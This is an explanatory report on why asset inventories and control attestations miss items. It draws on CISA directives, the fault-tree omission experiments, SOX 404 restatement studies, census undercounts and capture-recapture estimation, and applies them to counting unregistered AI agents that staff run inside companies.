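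CISA has since had to ask agencies again what devices they own. In a 2025 emergency directive, it told them to account for all their Cisco ASA and Firepower firewalls, which had serious flaws. In February 2026 it issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02 on *edge devices* that their makers no longer support. Edge devices, such as firewalls and routers, sit between a network and the internet. In a fact sheet on the FBI's IC3 website, US and British agencies warn that state-backed attackers use unsupported edge devices to get into networks and stay there.

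CISA gave federal agencies three months to inventory the edge devices on a list it supplied, and a year to remove those already past their support dates, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* reports that the full set of deadlines spans 24 months.

These orders suggest that discovery alone doesn't produce the details an agency needs in order to act. A scan may detect a device at an address without showing which model it is or whether the maker still supports it. An agency with a good inventory could have answered the orders from its records, but the lack of one doesn't prove that weekly discovery failed.

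*Internet of Things* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, examined how 22 civilian agencies inventory networked equipment such as building controls and laboratory instruments. The White House budget office had required initial inventories by September 2024. Two years after that deadline, 15 of the 22 agencies had one, 11 were keeping theirs up to date, and 10 had filled in all the required details for each device. Only 7 met all three requirements. Agencies blamed technical limits, a lack of resources and competing priorities.

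Directive 23-01 covers equipment of this kind if it has a network address. So after more than three years of required weekly discovery, about a third of these agencies had not used the results to build an inventory of this equipment. Like the CIS completeness score, the GAO figures don't measure how many devices are missing. An inventory could list every device and still fail because it lacked a software version.

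The Environmental Protection Agency has a problem closer to OPM's. An inspector general audit of the agency's 2024 compliance, covered by FedScoop, found that the agency lacked a complete and accurate inventory of its information systems. Such an inventory differs from the list of machines that Directive 23-01 produces. An information system may run on dozens of machines, or on machines owned by another company, and a scan that finds every machine still does not show which system each one belongs to.

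CISA also has little power to make agencies close a known gap. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) describes a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general of compliance with a different directive, on security settings for cloud software. By the June 2025 deadline, 88 of 102 agencies had not put all the mandatory settings in place, and 78 still did not comply eight months later, although the required settings and the agencies that lacked them were both known. The inspector general concluded that CISA lacked the authority to make agencies adopt the settings.

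## Why control reports overlook what is missing

In the review of cloud security settings, CISA at least knew which agencies had fallen short. Nothing in the Energy Department's list of 44 cloud projects suggested that about two thirds of the department's projects were missing from it. An overseer might vouch for such a list because it doesn't occur to anyone that something is missing, because the missing systems give no sign that they exist, or because a reassuring report benefits the person who signs it. Psychologists have used diagrams of car trouble to study the failure to imagine what is missing. Accounting researchers have studied reassuring reports using company accounts that later turned out to be wrong.

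### Reasons a car won't start

A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Engineers use fault trees to estimate risks such as a leak of radioactive waste. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when a tree is missing branches.

Each student in the experiment received a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, delaying a trip by at least a minute, and estimated how many of every 100 delays belonged under each branch. One group's diagram had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. It also had a seventh branch for "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the named branches. One group saw battery, fuel and engine, and the other saw starting, ignition and mischief. The instructions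 warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

If a branch is deleted from a diagram of why cars fail to start, any delays that belonged under it now belong under "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that students with the full diagram put 7.8% of delays under "all other problems" and 39.0% under starting, ignition and mischief together. Students whose diagram lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14.0% there.

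| Group and branches shown | "Other" with the full diagram | "Other" expected with the short diagram | "Other" as estimated | Part of the deleted share that moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics: battery, fuel, engine | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

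The 14.0% is close to what students would have said if they had forgotten the deleted branches entirely. Dropping starting, ignition and mischief from the full diagram's answers and rescaling the rest to 100% raises the battery's share from 26.4% to 43.2% and "other" from 7.8% to 12.8%. The students who saw the short diagram gave the battery 43.2% and "other" 14.0%. In effect, they calculated shares of the causes shown instead of all causes, much like an overseer who treats reported coverage as true coverage. The match is looser for the other short diagram, where the same calculation gives 16.7% for "other" and students said 22.7%.

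The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who had an average of about 15 years of experience, and concluded that they were almost as insensitive to the deletions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because on the same short diagram the mechanics moved 41% of the deleted share to "other", compared with 16% for the students. But the mechanics still lost track of more than half of what the diagram left out, and only 29 of them took part.

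In a second study with students, those who saw a short diagram also judged starting failures of all kinds to be less common. If overseers react similarly, an incomplete inventory could make the whole job look smaller as well as better covered.

The expected figures in the table come from other people's answers, not from repair records, so they show that the groups were inconsistent with each other but not that "other" accounts for 46.8% of delays. The full diagram is also incomplete, so the students who saw it may also have assigned too small a share to "other".

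### Why people shortchange "all other problems"

Slovic and colleagues attribute the result to *availability*, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Unlike a branch labeled "ignition", one labeled "all other problems" doesn't remind people of specific faults.

Two other explanations would be less worrying. The categories might be ambiguous. If there is no ignition branch, a student who hasn't forgotten about bad spark plugs may file them under "engine". Or students may reasonably trust that whoever drew the diagram included the main causes and left only rare ones for "other".

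Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the diagram's cover story was, and separately observed how people thought of causes and how they sorted them into categories. Availability and ambiguity both contributed, but credibility had no measurable effect. This probably doesn't settle how much trust matters at work, because a manager has often relied on an inventory for years, while the participants only read a cover story in a laboratory.

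In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen proposed another explanation, that people start by assigning equal probability to every listed category and then adjust too little. Across five studies, participants' estimates leaned toward equal probabilities for whichever categories the question listed. The bias was weaker in people who knew the subject better, but top experts in decision analysis still showed it. Fox and Clemen also argued that availability and ambiguity could not fully account for the bias.

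Equal shares can't fully explain the car results either. With four categories, an equal share is 25%, so someone who starts "other" there and moves partway toward a belief of about 47% should end up between the two. But all three groups in the table ended up below 25%. Even if students and mechanics began with equal shares, something else must have pushed "other" down, and availability is a good candidate.

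Recent evidence for the equal-shares effect is fairly good, though it doesn't come from fault trees. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four earlier studies with 603 Americans. As an example of the method, some people judge the chance that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, and others judge the chance that the week's hottest day will be Sunday. The questions mean the same thing, but the first suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven. Most of the original results held up, with smaller effects. Support was inconsistent from one of the questions and from a study of choices between gambles.

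In Ofir's *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), better-informed people also came closer to the right adjustment but still fell short. People who came up with more reasons for a failure gave "other" a smaller share, apparently because they found it hard to think of so many and took the difficulty as a sign that there wasn't much left to find. This mainly affected people who knew little about the subject. If a manager asks new staff to name twenty unregistered systems and they run out of ideas after eight, the exercise could therefore leave them more confident in the inventory than before.

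### Who vouches for a company's controls

US listed companies have had to sign a report on their own controls since 2004. The requirement comes from Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The section covers *internal controls over financial reporting*, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as a rule that the employee who enters a payment can't also approve it.

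According to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §7262*, which reproduces the law, management must accept responsibility for these controls and state in the annual report how well they worked at the end of the year. The accounting firm that audits the company must then give its own opinion on management's assessment. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) explains that in 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from the auditor requirement, so they need only management's statement.

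A company has to disclose any *material weakness*, a flaw in its controls that leaves a reasonable chance of a significant error in its accounts going uncaught. Outsiders usually struggle to check whether a company has disclosed them all. But when a company *restates* its accounts, it publishes a corrected version and often explains what went wrong. If a weak control caused the error, researchers can check whether the company disclosed that weakness in its original annual report.

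Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied restating companies that had a known control weakness while their accounts were wrong. All of them should have reported a material weakness, but only 32.4% did, and that proportion fell over time. The rest told investors that their controls were effective, and their auditors agreed.

Hamilton (2008) describes a US Treasury study that found a similar figure. Of the 349 larger companies that restated their accounts in 2004, 137 (39%) had reported ineffective controls. The study was not limited to companies with a known weakness, so some of the others may have had no weakness to report.

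A later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu covered 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and 2010. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, 134 of them had reported a material weakness beforehand, and another 314 admitted to one only when they restated. Of the 448 that acknowledged a weakness, 30% did so in time to warn investors. The remaining 211 companies never explicitly acknowledged one.

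Restating companies are not typical. The sample leaves out companies that found a weakness early and may have fixed it without ever needing to restate, as well as companies whose weakness never led to an error that anyone noticed. These omissions bias the rate in opposite directions, so the reporting rate for all weaknesses could be higher or lower than 32.4%. *Material weakness disclosures and restatement announcements* also notes that many restatements in this period corrected errors too small to matter to investors. Even so, in 2015 the US audit regulator listed restatements for fraud or other misconduct as a sign of poor audit quality if nobody had previously reported a material weakness.

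Recent totals are hard to interpret for the same reason. KPMG (2025) examined 3,502 annual reports from 2023 and 2024, excluding newly listed companies, and found that 8% disclosed a material weakness. If companies still reported only a third of their weaknesses, the true figure would be about 24%. But nobody has shown that the one-third rate applies to companies in general, or that it still holds, so the 24% only illustrates how far above 8% the true figure could be.

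Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*, a review of twenty years of these reports, found that the rate of adverse opinions on controls had fallen for two years in a row by 2025. Ideagen attributes the fall to newer companies no longer filing reports, not to companies fixing their controls. In 2025, 76% of management's adverse reports came from companies that had made one before, so most confirmed a problem investors had already heard about.

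### Which companies kept quiet

Rice and Weber examined why so many companies had reported nothing. Companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they needed to raise money from outside investors, were larger, used one of the biggest audit firms, or paid their auditors more for non-audit work. They were more likely to report one if they were in poor financial health, had earlier accounting or control problems, had a new auditor or new managers, or had auditors who put in more effort.

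Some of these patterns have innocent explanations. A faulty procedure is probably harder to find in a large company than in a small one. The link with raising money is harder to explain that way, because needing a loan makes a weakness more expensive to announce but no harder to find. Fees for other work could also give an auditor a reason to avoid upsetting a client.

The study *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* compared 56 companies that admitted to weaknesses only in a corrected version of their 2004 control report with 344 that admitted to them the first time. The late reporters tended to be larger, to use one of the four biggest audit firms, and to have more of what they paid their audit firm go to non-audit work. The reports alone don't show whether a company changed its answer because it had learned something new or because it could no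 longer avoid admitting what it knew.

Warning investors early may also have hurt companies. Rice, Weber and Wu compared companies that had restated their accounts. Those that had warned investors beforehand were about 6% more likely to face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, 5 to 10% more likely to face a class action lawsuit, and 15 to 26% more likely to lose their chief executive or finance chief within a year. The researchers controlled for the size and duration of the error and the stock market's reaction. They suggest that an earlier warning makes it hard for managers to claim afterward that they didn't know.

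This doesn't mean that a manager who discovers a weakness would do better to hide it. The comparison includes only companies that later restated, and a manager can't know in advance whether that will happen. Reporting a weakness might lead the company to fix it and avoid a restatement. Companies that report weaknesses also tend to be in worse financial shape, which could by itself lead to an executive losing their job, and the listed control variables may not fully account for this. But if the law were working as intended, there should be at least some penalty for failing to report, and the researchers found no evidence of one.

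### Power's "control of control"

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described a broader problem in *The Audit Society* (1997), several years before section 404 existed. Audits in Britain were then spreading from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Power argued that auditors cannot observe most of the work they have to judge. A hospital, for example, treats too many patients for an auditor to watch, so it sets up its own procedures and keeps records to show that staff follow them. The auditor then checks those procedures and records. Power called this the "control of control".

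In Power's account, a clean audit can therefore confirm that a hospital has a system for reviewing mistakes without showing what fraction of mistakes the system catches. Staff also learn to produce the records that auditors want, which sometimes interferes with their real work. When a scandal shows that an audit failed, the usual response is to demand more audits. Power's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, reflects his worry that the process reassures people whether or not it finds anything.

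An agency can do well on both CISA's scan performance data and the CIS completeness score even if many of its devices are missing from the inventory.

Critics objected that Power grouped very different activities under "audit", from reviewing financial accounts to inspecting schools, and that he measured little. *The Audit Society* explains how empty checking could arise, but it doesn't show how common it is.

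Another objection is that checking the system is often sensible, because nobody can recheck millions of payments by hand. A working approval rule stops bad payments that no auditor would have seen, and section 404 requires auditors to test whether important controls actually operate. This objection is strong for payments that pass through the accounting system. It is weaker for a payment from a bank account that the company never entered in its books, because the approval rule could work every time it is used and never apply to that payment.

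Auditors can look beyond the system they are auditing. The inspectors general at OPM and NASA both used evidence from outside the official inventory, and auditors of company accounts have standard procedures for finding omitted items. So Power's argument is better read as a description of what audits tend toward when time and money are short than as a limit on what they can do.

Power worried that auditors would check controls instead of outcomes. Rice and Weber's results only partly support him. In two thirds of the companies they studied, managers and auditors didn't even describe the controls correctly.

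### What the evidence says about each cause

The failure to imagine omissions has the best experimental support. The car experiments changed only the diagram, and participants answered as if much of what was missing from it did not exist. The later studies reached different conclusions about the mechanism, but all found that people underestimate what a list leaves out and that expertise reduces the error without removing it. This evidence is limited because the participants were not responsible for anything and could not look for more causes, whereas an IT department usually can.

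There is less direct evidence that people become overconfident because nothing signals what they haven't seen. Slovic and colleagues describe bad drivers who speed and tailgate on trip after trip without an accident and take this as proof of their skill. They also cite the geographer Robert Kates, who in 1962 described how people on flood plains treated the largest recent flood as roughly the worst possible. Rice and Weber's finding that companies with earlier problems reported more weaknesses is consistent with this, since an earlier failure is a kind of signal, but those companies may also have reported more because they had less of a reputation to protect.

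The size of this effect should depend on how visible an overseer expects unknown systems to be. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that the inventory is complete and a 50% chance that many systems are missing, and a year then passes without any incident involving an unknown system. If missing systems would cause a noticeable incident in only 5% of months, there is a 54% chance of a year without incidents even when they exist, so the overseer should raise the probability that the inventory is complete to only 65%. If the overseer wrongly assumes that missing systems would cause an incident in half of all months, the same year raises that probability to more than 99.9%. An overseer can therefore reason correctly from a lack of incidents and still become far too confident by overestimating how visible missing systems would be. The intruder at JPL, for example, went unnoticed for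 months.

The evidence on rewards comes from companies with money at stake, so it is more relevant to overseers than the car diagrams. It is also less conclusive, because nobody assigned companies at random to need outside capital or to pay their auditors more. And it shows overconfidence in reports, not necessarily in people, since a manager may know about a weakness and sign anyway. Rewards can also make people overconfident if they discourage searches for systems that would lower reported coverage.

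### From individuals to organizations

A bias in individuals can also affect an organization that pools what they know, because averaging their estimates wouldn't help much. The students' 14.0% is already an average over 29 people, and it is still 33 percentage points too low because they all saw the same incomplete diagram. Staff who all consult the same inventory are in a similar position.

Combining their *lists* could work much better. A student who saw the battery, fuel and engine branches and another who saw starting, ignition and mischief would have had all six between them. An organization needs people who have seen different things, a way for them to report what they saw, and someone to merge the reports. The Energy Department and JPL had such people, but they didn't always report what they knew.

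Organizations also calculate many figures that an individual would have to guess, and software can divide 950 by 1,000 without psychological bias. But the car experiments are still relevant to the people who choose the denominator, and to the manager who reads "95%" and doesn't ask what the other branch should contain.

The section 404 research already studies organizations, but its subject is accounting, so applying it to computer systems means assuming that the findings carry over. Deciding whether a control weakness is "material" takes a good deal of judgment, which leaves room for a favorable answer. There may be less room for that in an IT inventory, because checking whether a printer is on a list doesn't take that kind of judgment. On the other hand, section 404 reports carry legal penalties, and at larger companies an outside auditor has to give an opinion on them. Most IT inventories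 have neither safeguard, and even reports with both missed most of the known weaknesses at restating companies.

To learn what staff privately believe, an organization could ask them for anonymous estimates of how many systems are missing, then compare these with the signed report and an independent count. If the estimates are as optimistic as the report, staff probably either haven't imagined that so many systems could be missing or have seen no signs of it, and a search would give them new information. Missouri's officials seem to have been in this position, since the number of unknown cloud services surprised them all. If the estimates are much more pessimistic than the report, staff already know about the gap, and the organization needs to find out why nobody has put it in writing.

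## How auditors and census takers estimate what was left out

An independent count is hard to do because it has to include systems that the overseer doesn't know about. Auditors and census takers have dealt with this problem for much longer than IT departments. An auditor can test whether a list leaves things out, and a census bureau can estimate how many people it missed, including people it never found.

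### Testing a list for missing items

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing US listed companies. Its standard on evidence, *AS 1105*, lists the claims a company implicitly makes when it publishes its accounts. One is *existence*, meaning that the assets and debts in the accounts are real. Another is *completeness*, meaning that the accounts include everything they should.

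To test whether recorded assets exist, an auditor picks entries from the ledger and looks for the things they describe. If the ledger lists a delivery van, she goes to see the van. But she could check every van in the ledger and never learn of one that nobody entered. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, says that an auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling recorded ones and has to sample from a source that includes the omitted items.

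The standard example is a search for unrecorded debts. Suppose a company's financial year ends on December 31. A repair firm fixes its boiler in mid-December, sends a bill in January and receives the money in February. The company owed that money on December 31, so the debt belongs in that year's accounts. If the bookkeeper left it out, an auditor who checks every debt on the list will miss it. She can find it by starting from the payments the company made in January and February. She reads the bill behind each payment to see when the work took place, then checks that any December work appears in the list of debts.

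This search misses a bill that the company still hasn't paid when the auditor looks, so she can also write to suppliers and lenders to ask what the company owes them. The PCAOB's *AS 2310* notes that leaving the amount blank for the supplier to fill in may produce more reliable evidence than asking it to confirm a figure, though fewer suppliers may reply. The Singapore accountants' institute, ISCA, warns against automatically choosing the suppliers with the largest balances on the company's list. A supplier that delivers every week but is supposedly owed nothing may be a better choice.

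An overseer of AI agents could run both kinds of test. To test existence, it would pick agents from its registry and check that they are still running. To test completeness, it might start from AI companies' bills for model use, trace each charge to an agent, and look for that agent in the registry. NASA's auditors did something similar at JPL when they started from outside scans. The Energy Department's data call relied on little besides asking staff what they run, which isn't enough. AS 1105 says the same about relying only on answers from a company's employees.

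A completeness test that finds no unrecorded debts still leaves some doubt. If an auditor picks 50 payments at random and none relates to an unrecorded debt, as many as 6% of all payments still could, at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 1%, she would need to check about 300 payments.

### The 2020 US census

Every ten years the US Census Bureau tries to count everyone in the country. It then runs a Post-Enumeration Survey, a second count in a sample of small areas, and matches the people in the survey to those in the census. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) explains that the survey staff make their own list of addresses instead of using the census list. If they used the census list, a home missing from it would be missing from both counts.

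According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2020 Census Data Quality Results* (2022), the 2020 census counted 323.2 million people living in households, and the survey estimated the true number at 323.9 million. The estimated *net error* was therefore an undercount of 782,000 people, or 0.24%. The press release *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022) gives a standard error of 0.25%, so the true net error could easily have been zero.

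But the Bureau also estimated that the census had omitted 18.8 million people, about 24 times the net error. The totals are close because other mistakes added almost as many people as the omissions removed:

| In millions | Census count | Survey estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People the census counted correctly | 305.1 | 305.1 |
| Duplicates and other records that should not have been there | 7.2 | – |
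| People the Bureau filled in without enough information about them | 10.9 | – |
| People the census omitted | – | 18.8 |
| Total | 323.2 | 323.9 |

The census included about 18 million records that were wrong or filled in, and it lacked 18.8 million correct ones. The net undercount was therefore about 0.8 million.

"Omitted" here covers everyone the census did not count correctly, including people it missed altogether. For most of the 10.9 million people it filled in, the Bureau knew how many lived at the address but not who they were. Some of them were probably among the 18.8 million omitted. Even if all of them were, the census total would still have missed about 8 million people, and duplicates and other mistaken records hid most of that gap.

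An inventory can have the same problem. Suppose a company has 1,000 AI agents running and 1,000 entries in its registry, but 200 of those entries are duplicates or agents that no longer run. The totals match, yet 200 running agents are missing from the registry.

The errors did not cancel out within each group of people.

| Group | Net error | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in households | −0.24% | 5.8% |
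| White, not Hispanic | +1.64% | 3.5% |
| Asian | +2.62% | 3.5% |
| Black | −3.30% | 10.2% |
| Hispanic | −4.99% | 10.5% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native, on reservations | −5.64% | 13.5% |
| Homeowners | +0.43% | 4.2% |
| Renters | −1.48% | 8.8% |

The census also undercounted children under five by 2.79%. These differences matter because the government uses census figures to divide seats in Congress and public money. The National Academies point out that a census with an accurate total but large differences between groups could be less fair than one that missed 1 or 2% of everybody. They cite a simulation in which correcting the state counts would have given Florida three new House seats instead of one. They advise caution about this result because the state estimates came from a national statistical model.

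The survey failed to get a usable interview from 16.8% of the occupied homes it tried, compared with 3.6% in 2010, partly because of the pandemic. The Bureau has published margins of error for the sampling but not for other sources of error, such as matching people whose details were incomplete, so the group figures are less certain than reporting them to two decimal places implies.

### Estimating how many both counts missed

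The survey missed people too, so the Bureau can't simply add the people the survey found to the people in the census. It has to estimate how many people both missed. It does this with *capture-recapture*, a method biologists use to count animals. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches more and sees how many have a mark. If half of them do, her first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

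In general, if one count finds $n_1$ items, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ items appear in both, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}.$$

The Bureau starts from this formula and then adjusts for duplicates, missing information and other complications.

A company could use the same formula for AI agents. Suppose it finds 120 agents in its network logs and 90 in its identity records, which show the accounts and access keys that software uses to log in. Forty agents appear in both, so the log search found 40 of the 90 agents in the identity records, or 44%. If the log search found the same share of all the company's agents, the total is 120 × 90 / 40 = 270.

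| | In identity records | Not in identity records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In network logs | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Not in network logs | 50 | 100 (estimated) | 150 |
| Total | 90 | 180 | 270 |

The company has seen 40 + 80 + 50 = 170 agents, and the formula gives an estimate of 100 more. If the company monitored all 170, it could report 100% coverage, but true coverage would be 63%.

The formula tends to give too high a number when the counts are small, and gives no answer at all if the overlap is zero. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction in 1951:

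$$N = \frac{(n_1 + 1)(n_2 + 1)}{m + 1} - 1 = \frac{121 \times 91}{41} - 1 \approx 268.$$

The correction makes little difference here. Chance matters more, because the standard error is about 25, which gives a 95% range of roughly 219 to 317 agents. That would include about 50 to 150 agents the company hasn't seen.

### What can make the estimate wrong

That range allows only for random error. It assumes that the two searches are independent, that every agent has some chance of turning up, and that the company can tell when two records describe the same agent. The table shows how large the errors can be when these or similar assumptions fail. The second and third rows assume that 270 was the right answer to the original example.

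| Problem | Example | Estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both searches tend to find the same agents | Each search has an 80% chance of finding each of 100 agents and a 10% chance of finding each of 200 others | 152 | 300 |
| Neither search can find some agents | The original example, plus 150 agents on private laptops | 270 | 420 |
| The company misses some matches | The original example, but staff recognize only 30 of the 40 matches | 360 | 270 |
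| Agents come and go | 100 agents run at any time, half are replaced between the searches, and each search finds everything running | 200 | 100 |

The problem in the first row is probably the most common. An agent that runs all day on a company server generates a lot of traffic and probably has its own account, so both searches are likely to find it. A script that an analyst runs for a few seconds under her own login may escape both. The overlap is then large because both searches find the easy agents, and this makes the formula's estimate of how many agents are left to find too low.

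An extreme case is the earlier example in which a scan detected 1,600 of 2,500 systems, including all 1,000 in the inventory. The formula estimates the total as 1,000 × 1,600 / 1,000 = 1,600, which wrongly implies that the scan found everything.

The census may have this problem with young children. The Bureau also estimates the population from records of births, deaths and migration. By its middle estimate from these records, the census undercounted children under five by 5.4%, almost twice the survey's figure of 2.79%. A likely reason is that parents who leave a baby off the census form may also forget to mention the baby to a survey interviewer, so both the census and the survey miss the child.

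One remedy is to estimate easy and hard cases separately. In the first row of the table, each search would find about 80 of the 100 easy agents, with 64 in common, which gives 80 × 80 / 64 = 100. Each would find about 20 of the 200 hard agents, with 2 in common, which gives 20 × 20 / 2 = 200. The two estimates add up to 300, the correct total. The Bureau similarly allows for differences between groups such as owners and renters. But separate estimates work only if the company knows what makes an agent hard to find, and an overlap of two agents is too small to give a reliable estimate.

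Another remedy is to make one of the counts random. If a company picks staff computers at random and searches them thoroughly, every agent on those computers has the same chance of turning up, whether or not it leaves traces in the logs. Even a heavily biased log search then doesn't distort the estimate. This is harder to do with existing records. *One-step Estimation of Networked Population Size* (2017), a paper on counting hidden groups of people, warns that police arrests and hospital admissions can seldom be treated as random samples of such groups. Security alerts have the same weakness, since they mostly pick up agents that do something suspicious.

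Neither remedy helps with agents that no search can reach. An employee might run an agent on a private laptop and home connection, using an account he pays for himself. Adding 150 such agents changes none of the three numbers in the formula, so the estimate stays at 270. The census survey has a similar gap because it leaves out college dormitories, nursing homes, prisons and remote parts of Alaska. The census counted about 8 million people in these places. The survey suggested that the census had undercounted people aged 18 to 29, while the estimate from birth and migration records mostly showed an overcount. The National Academies think the two estimates differ probably because the census made significant errors in college housing, which the survey did not cover.

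Other problems make the estimate too high instead. Network logs may identify an agent by its address and identity records by its account name, so staff can easily mistake one agent for two. The estimate is also too high if the searches tend to find different agents, for example if the logs cover mainly office computers and the identity records mainly cloud services. With only two lists, a company can't tell from the numbers alone which of these problems it has. A third list would let it check for some of them.

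### How well the method has worked on software

Software engineers have tested capture-recapture more carefully than most others in computing. They use it to estimate how many defects remain in a document or program after several people have inspected it. Each inspector's list of defects is one "catch".

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) compared such estimates with known totals. It used experiments in which software professionals at NASA had separately read documents describing what a program should do. One document, for a cash machine, contained 29 defects. The researchers estimated the total number of defects from the lists made by every possible group of two or more inspectors.

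The typical estimate was too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough to use, and even the best version for three inspectors was typically off by more than 27%. With four or more, the typical error fell to between 5% and 16% for versions that allow some defects to be harder to find than others. The version that Briand and colleagues preferred uses the number of defects that only one inspector found. If there are many of these, there are probably many that nobody found.

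The estimates may have been slightly further below the true number of defects than they seemed. For the documents from actual NASA projects, the "known" defects were those that people discovered later in development, so the total leaves out any that nobody ever discovered.

Briand and colleagues suggested that a team could correct for the bias by measuring the error in its past estimates. A larger study, *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000), tried this and found theoretical limitations, which the data confirmed. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, had more success with a correction based partly on past experience. But according to Briand and colleagues, the inspectors in that experiment were looking for spelling and grammar mistakes in an ordinary text,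 which may be easier to predict than software defects.

An older technique is to plant defects and see how many the inspectors find. A company could do this with agents. Suppose its security team secretly sets up 20 harmless test agents, and a search finds 15 of them along with 90 real ones. If the search also finds 75% of real agents, there are 90 / 0.75 = 120 real agents in total. Software engineers objected decades ago that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones, so a search that finds 75% of the test agents may find a much smaller share of the real ones. But if the search misses most of the test agents, the company has learned with little effort that it probably misses most of the real ones too.

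*Estimating IPv4 address space usage with capture-recapture* (Zander, Andrew and Armitage, 2013) applies the method to a problem closer to asset discovery, estimating how many internet addresses were in use. Many devices don't answer a "ping", a short message that asks a device to respond, so the researchers combined ping results with traffic records and server logs. They estimated that at least 950 million to 1.09 billion addresses were in use. The accuracy of this estimate is hard to judge because nobody has a complete list of the devices on the internet.

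Researchers can check an estimate in a simulation, where they know the true number. *Onions in the Crosshairs* (2017) simulated an attacker who uses the two-count formula to estimate how many people visit a website through Tor, a network that hides who is visiting. The estimates were reasonable when the site had few visitors, but far off when its visitors made up just 1% of all Tor users.

Most of the software research tests the method instead of reporting what happened when companies relied on it. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* concluded that the field needed more experience of real use. There don't seem to be any published capture-recapture estimates of the number of AI agents inside a company, although OpenAI has compared its monitor's alerts with reports from staff. If agents behave like software defects, a company with only two sources should expect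 its estimate of 270 to be too low. At least four sources would be better, and the company could perhaps add bills from AI companies and a thorough search of randomly chosen computers.

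## Unknown AI agents inside companies

Evidence about AI agents in ordinary companies comes mainly from surveys of security staff and executives. Security software companies paid for most of these surveys. The best-known one seems to show that security staff are overconfident about knowing which agents their companies have, but companies that track their agents well could have given the same answers.

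### How an agent arrives without anyone registering it

Cloud services let staff sign up for software without the IT department, and AI now lets them build software without the department too. In SecureWorld's *Shadow AI's Next Act* (2026), Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, says "anyone with a browser can wire up an agent over lunch." The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) mentions several ways this happens, including a quick script, a plugin and a feature somebody switches on in software the company already has.

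Suppose a furniture retailer's IT department has to approve all new software. An analyst there writes a short script that sends each supplier email to a language model and then changes the delivery dates in a spreadsheet. She installs no new product, so the software inventory doesn't change. A colleague who can't program could build the same thing in a *no-code* tool by arranging boxes on a screen.

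The retailer has also approved a chatbot for drafting text. An employee adds a plugin that lets it read files and send messages, which makes it an agent, but the inventory still lists it as an approved writing aid. Such add-ons can give a chatbot extensive access to a computer. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security company Reco examined 500 public MCP servers, programs that connect AI models to data and tools. Half of them could run commands directly on a computer's operating system, and more than eight in ten could read or write local files.

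An agent turned on inside existing software is even harder to notice. Suppose an update adds an agent to the retailer's customer-service software, and a sales manager turns it on. The retailer has no new supplier and perhaps no new bill, and the software's network traffic still goes to the same company.

Finally, an employee may let an assistant act through his own account. The logs then show the assistant's messages as his. Security Point Break (2026) reports a survey that the Alliance ran for the security company Aembit, in which 31% of organizations said that agents sometimes used a human user's identity and 43% relied on shared or generic accounts. Of the organizations surveyed, 68% could not very clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. This makes it hard for companies to count their agents from identity records.

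Most people who take these routes seem to know that they should have asked for approval. For Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), a research firm asked office workers why they used unapproved AI tools. Eighty percent said using their own accounts was easier, 78% said their team already did it, and 57% said approval was too slow or difficult. Only 6% said they hadn't known they needed approval. In the older study of employees who broke IT standards, 80% hadn't known.

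### What the Token Security survey found

In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online. Token Security, which sells software that finds and controls AI agents, paid for the survey. Of the respondents, 68% had high confidence in their visibility into agents, while 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year and 41% had done so more than once.

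The unknown agents most often turned up in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%). Developer-created workflows and software with built-in automation followed at 40% each.

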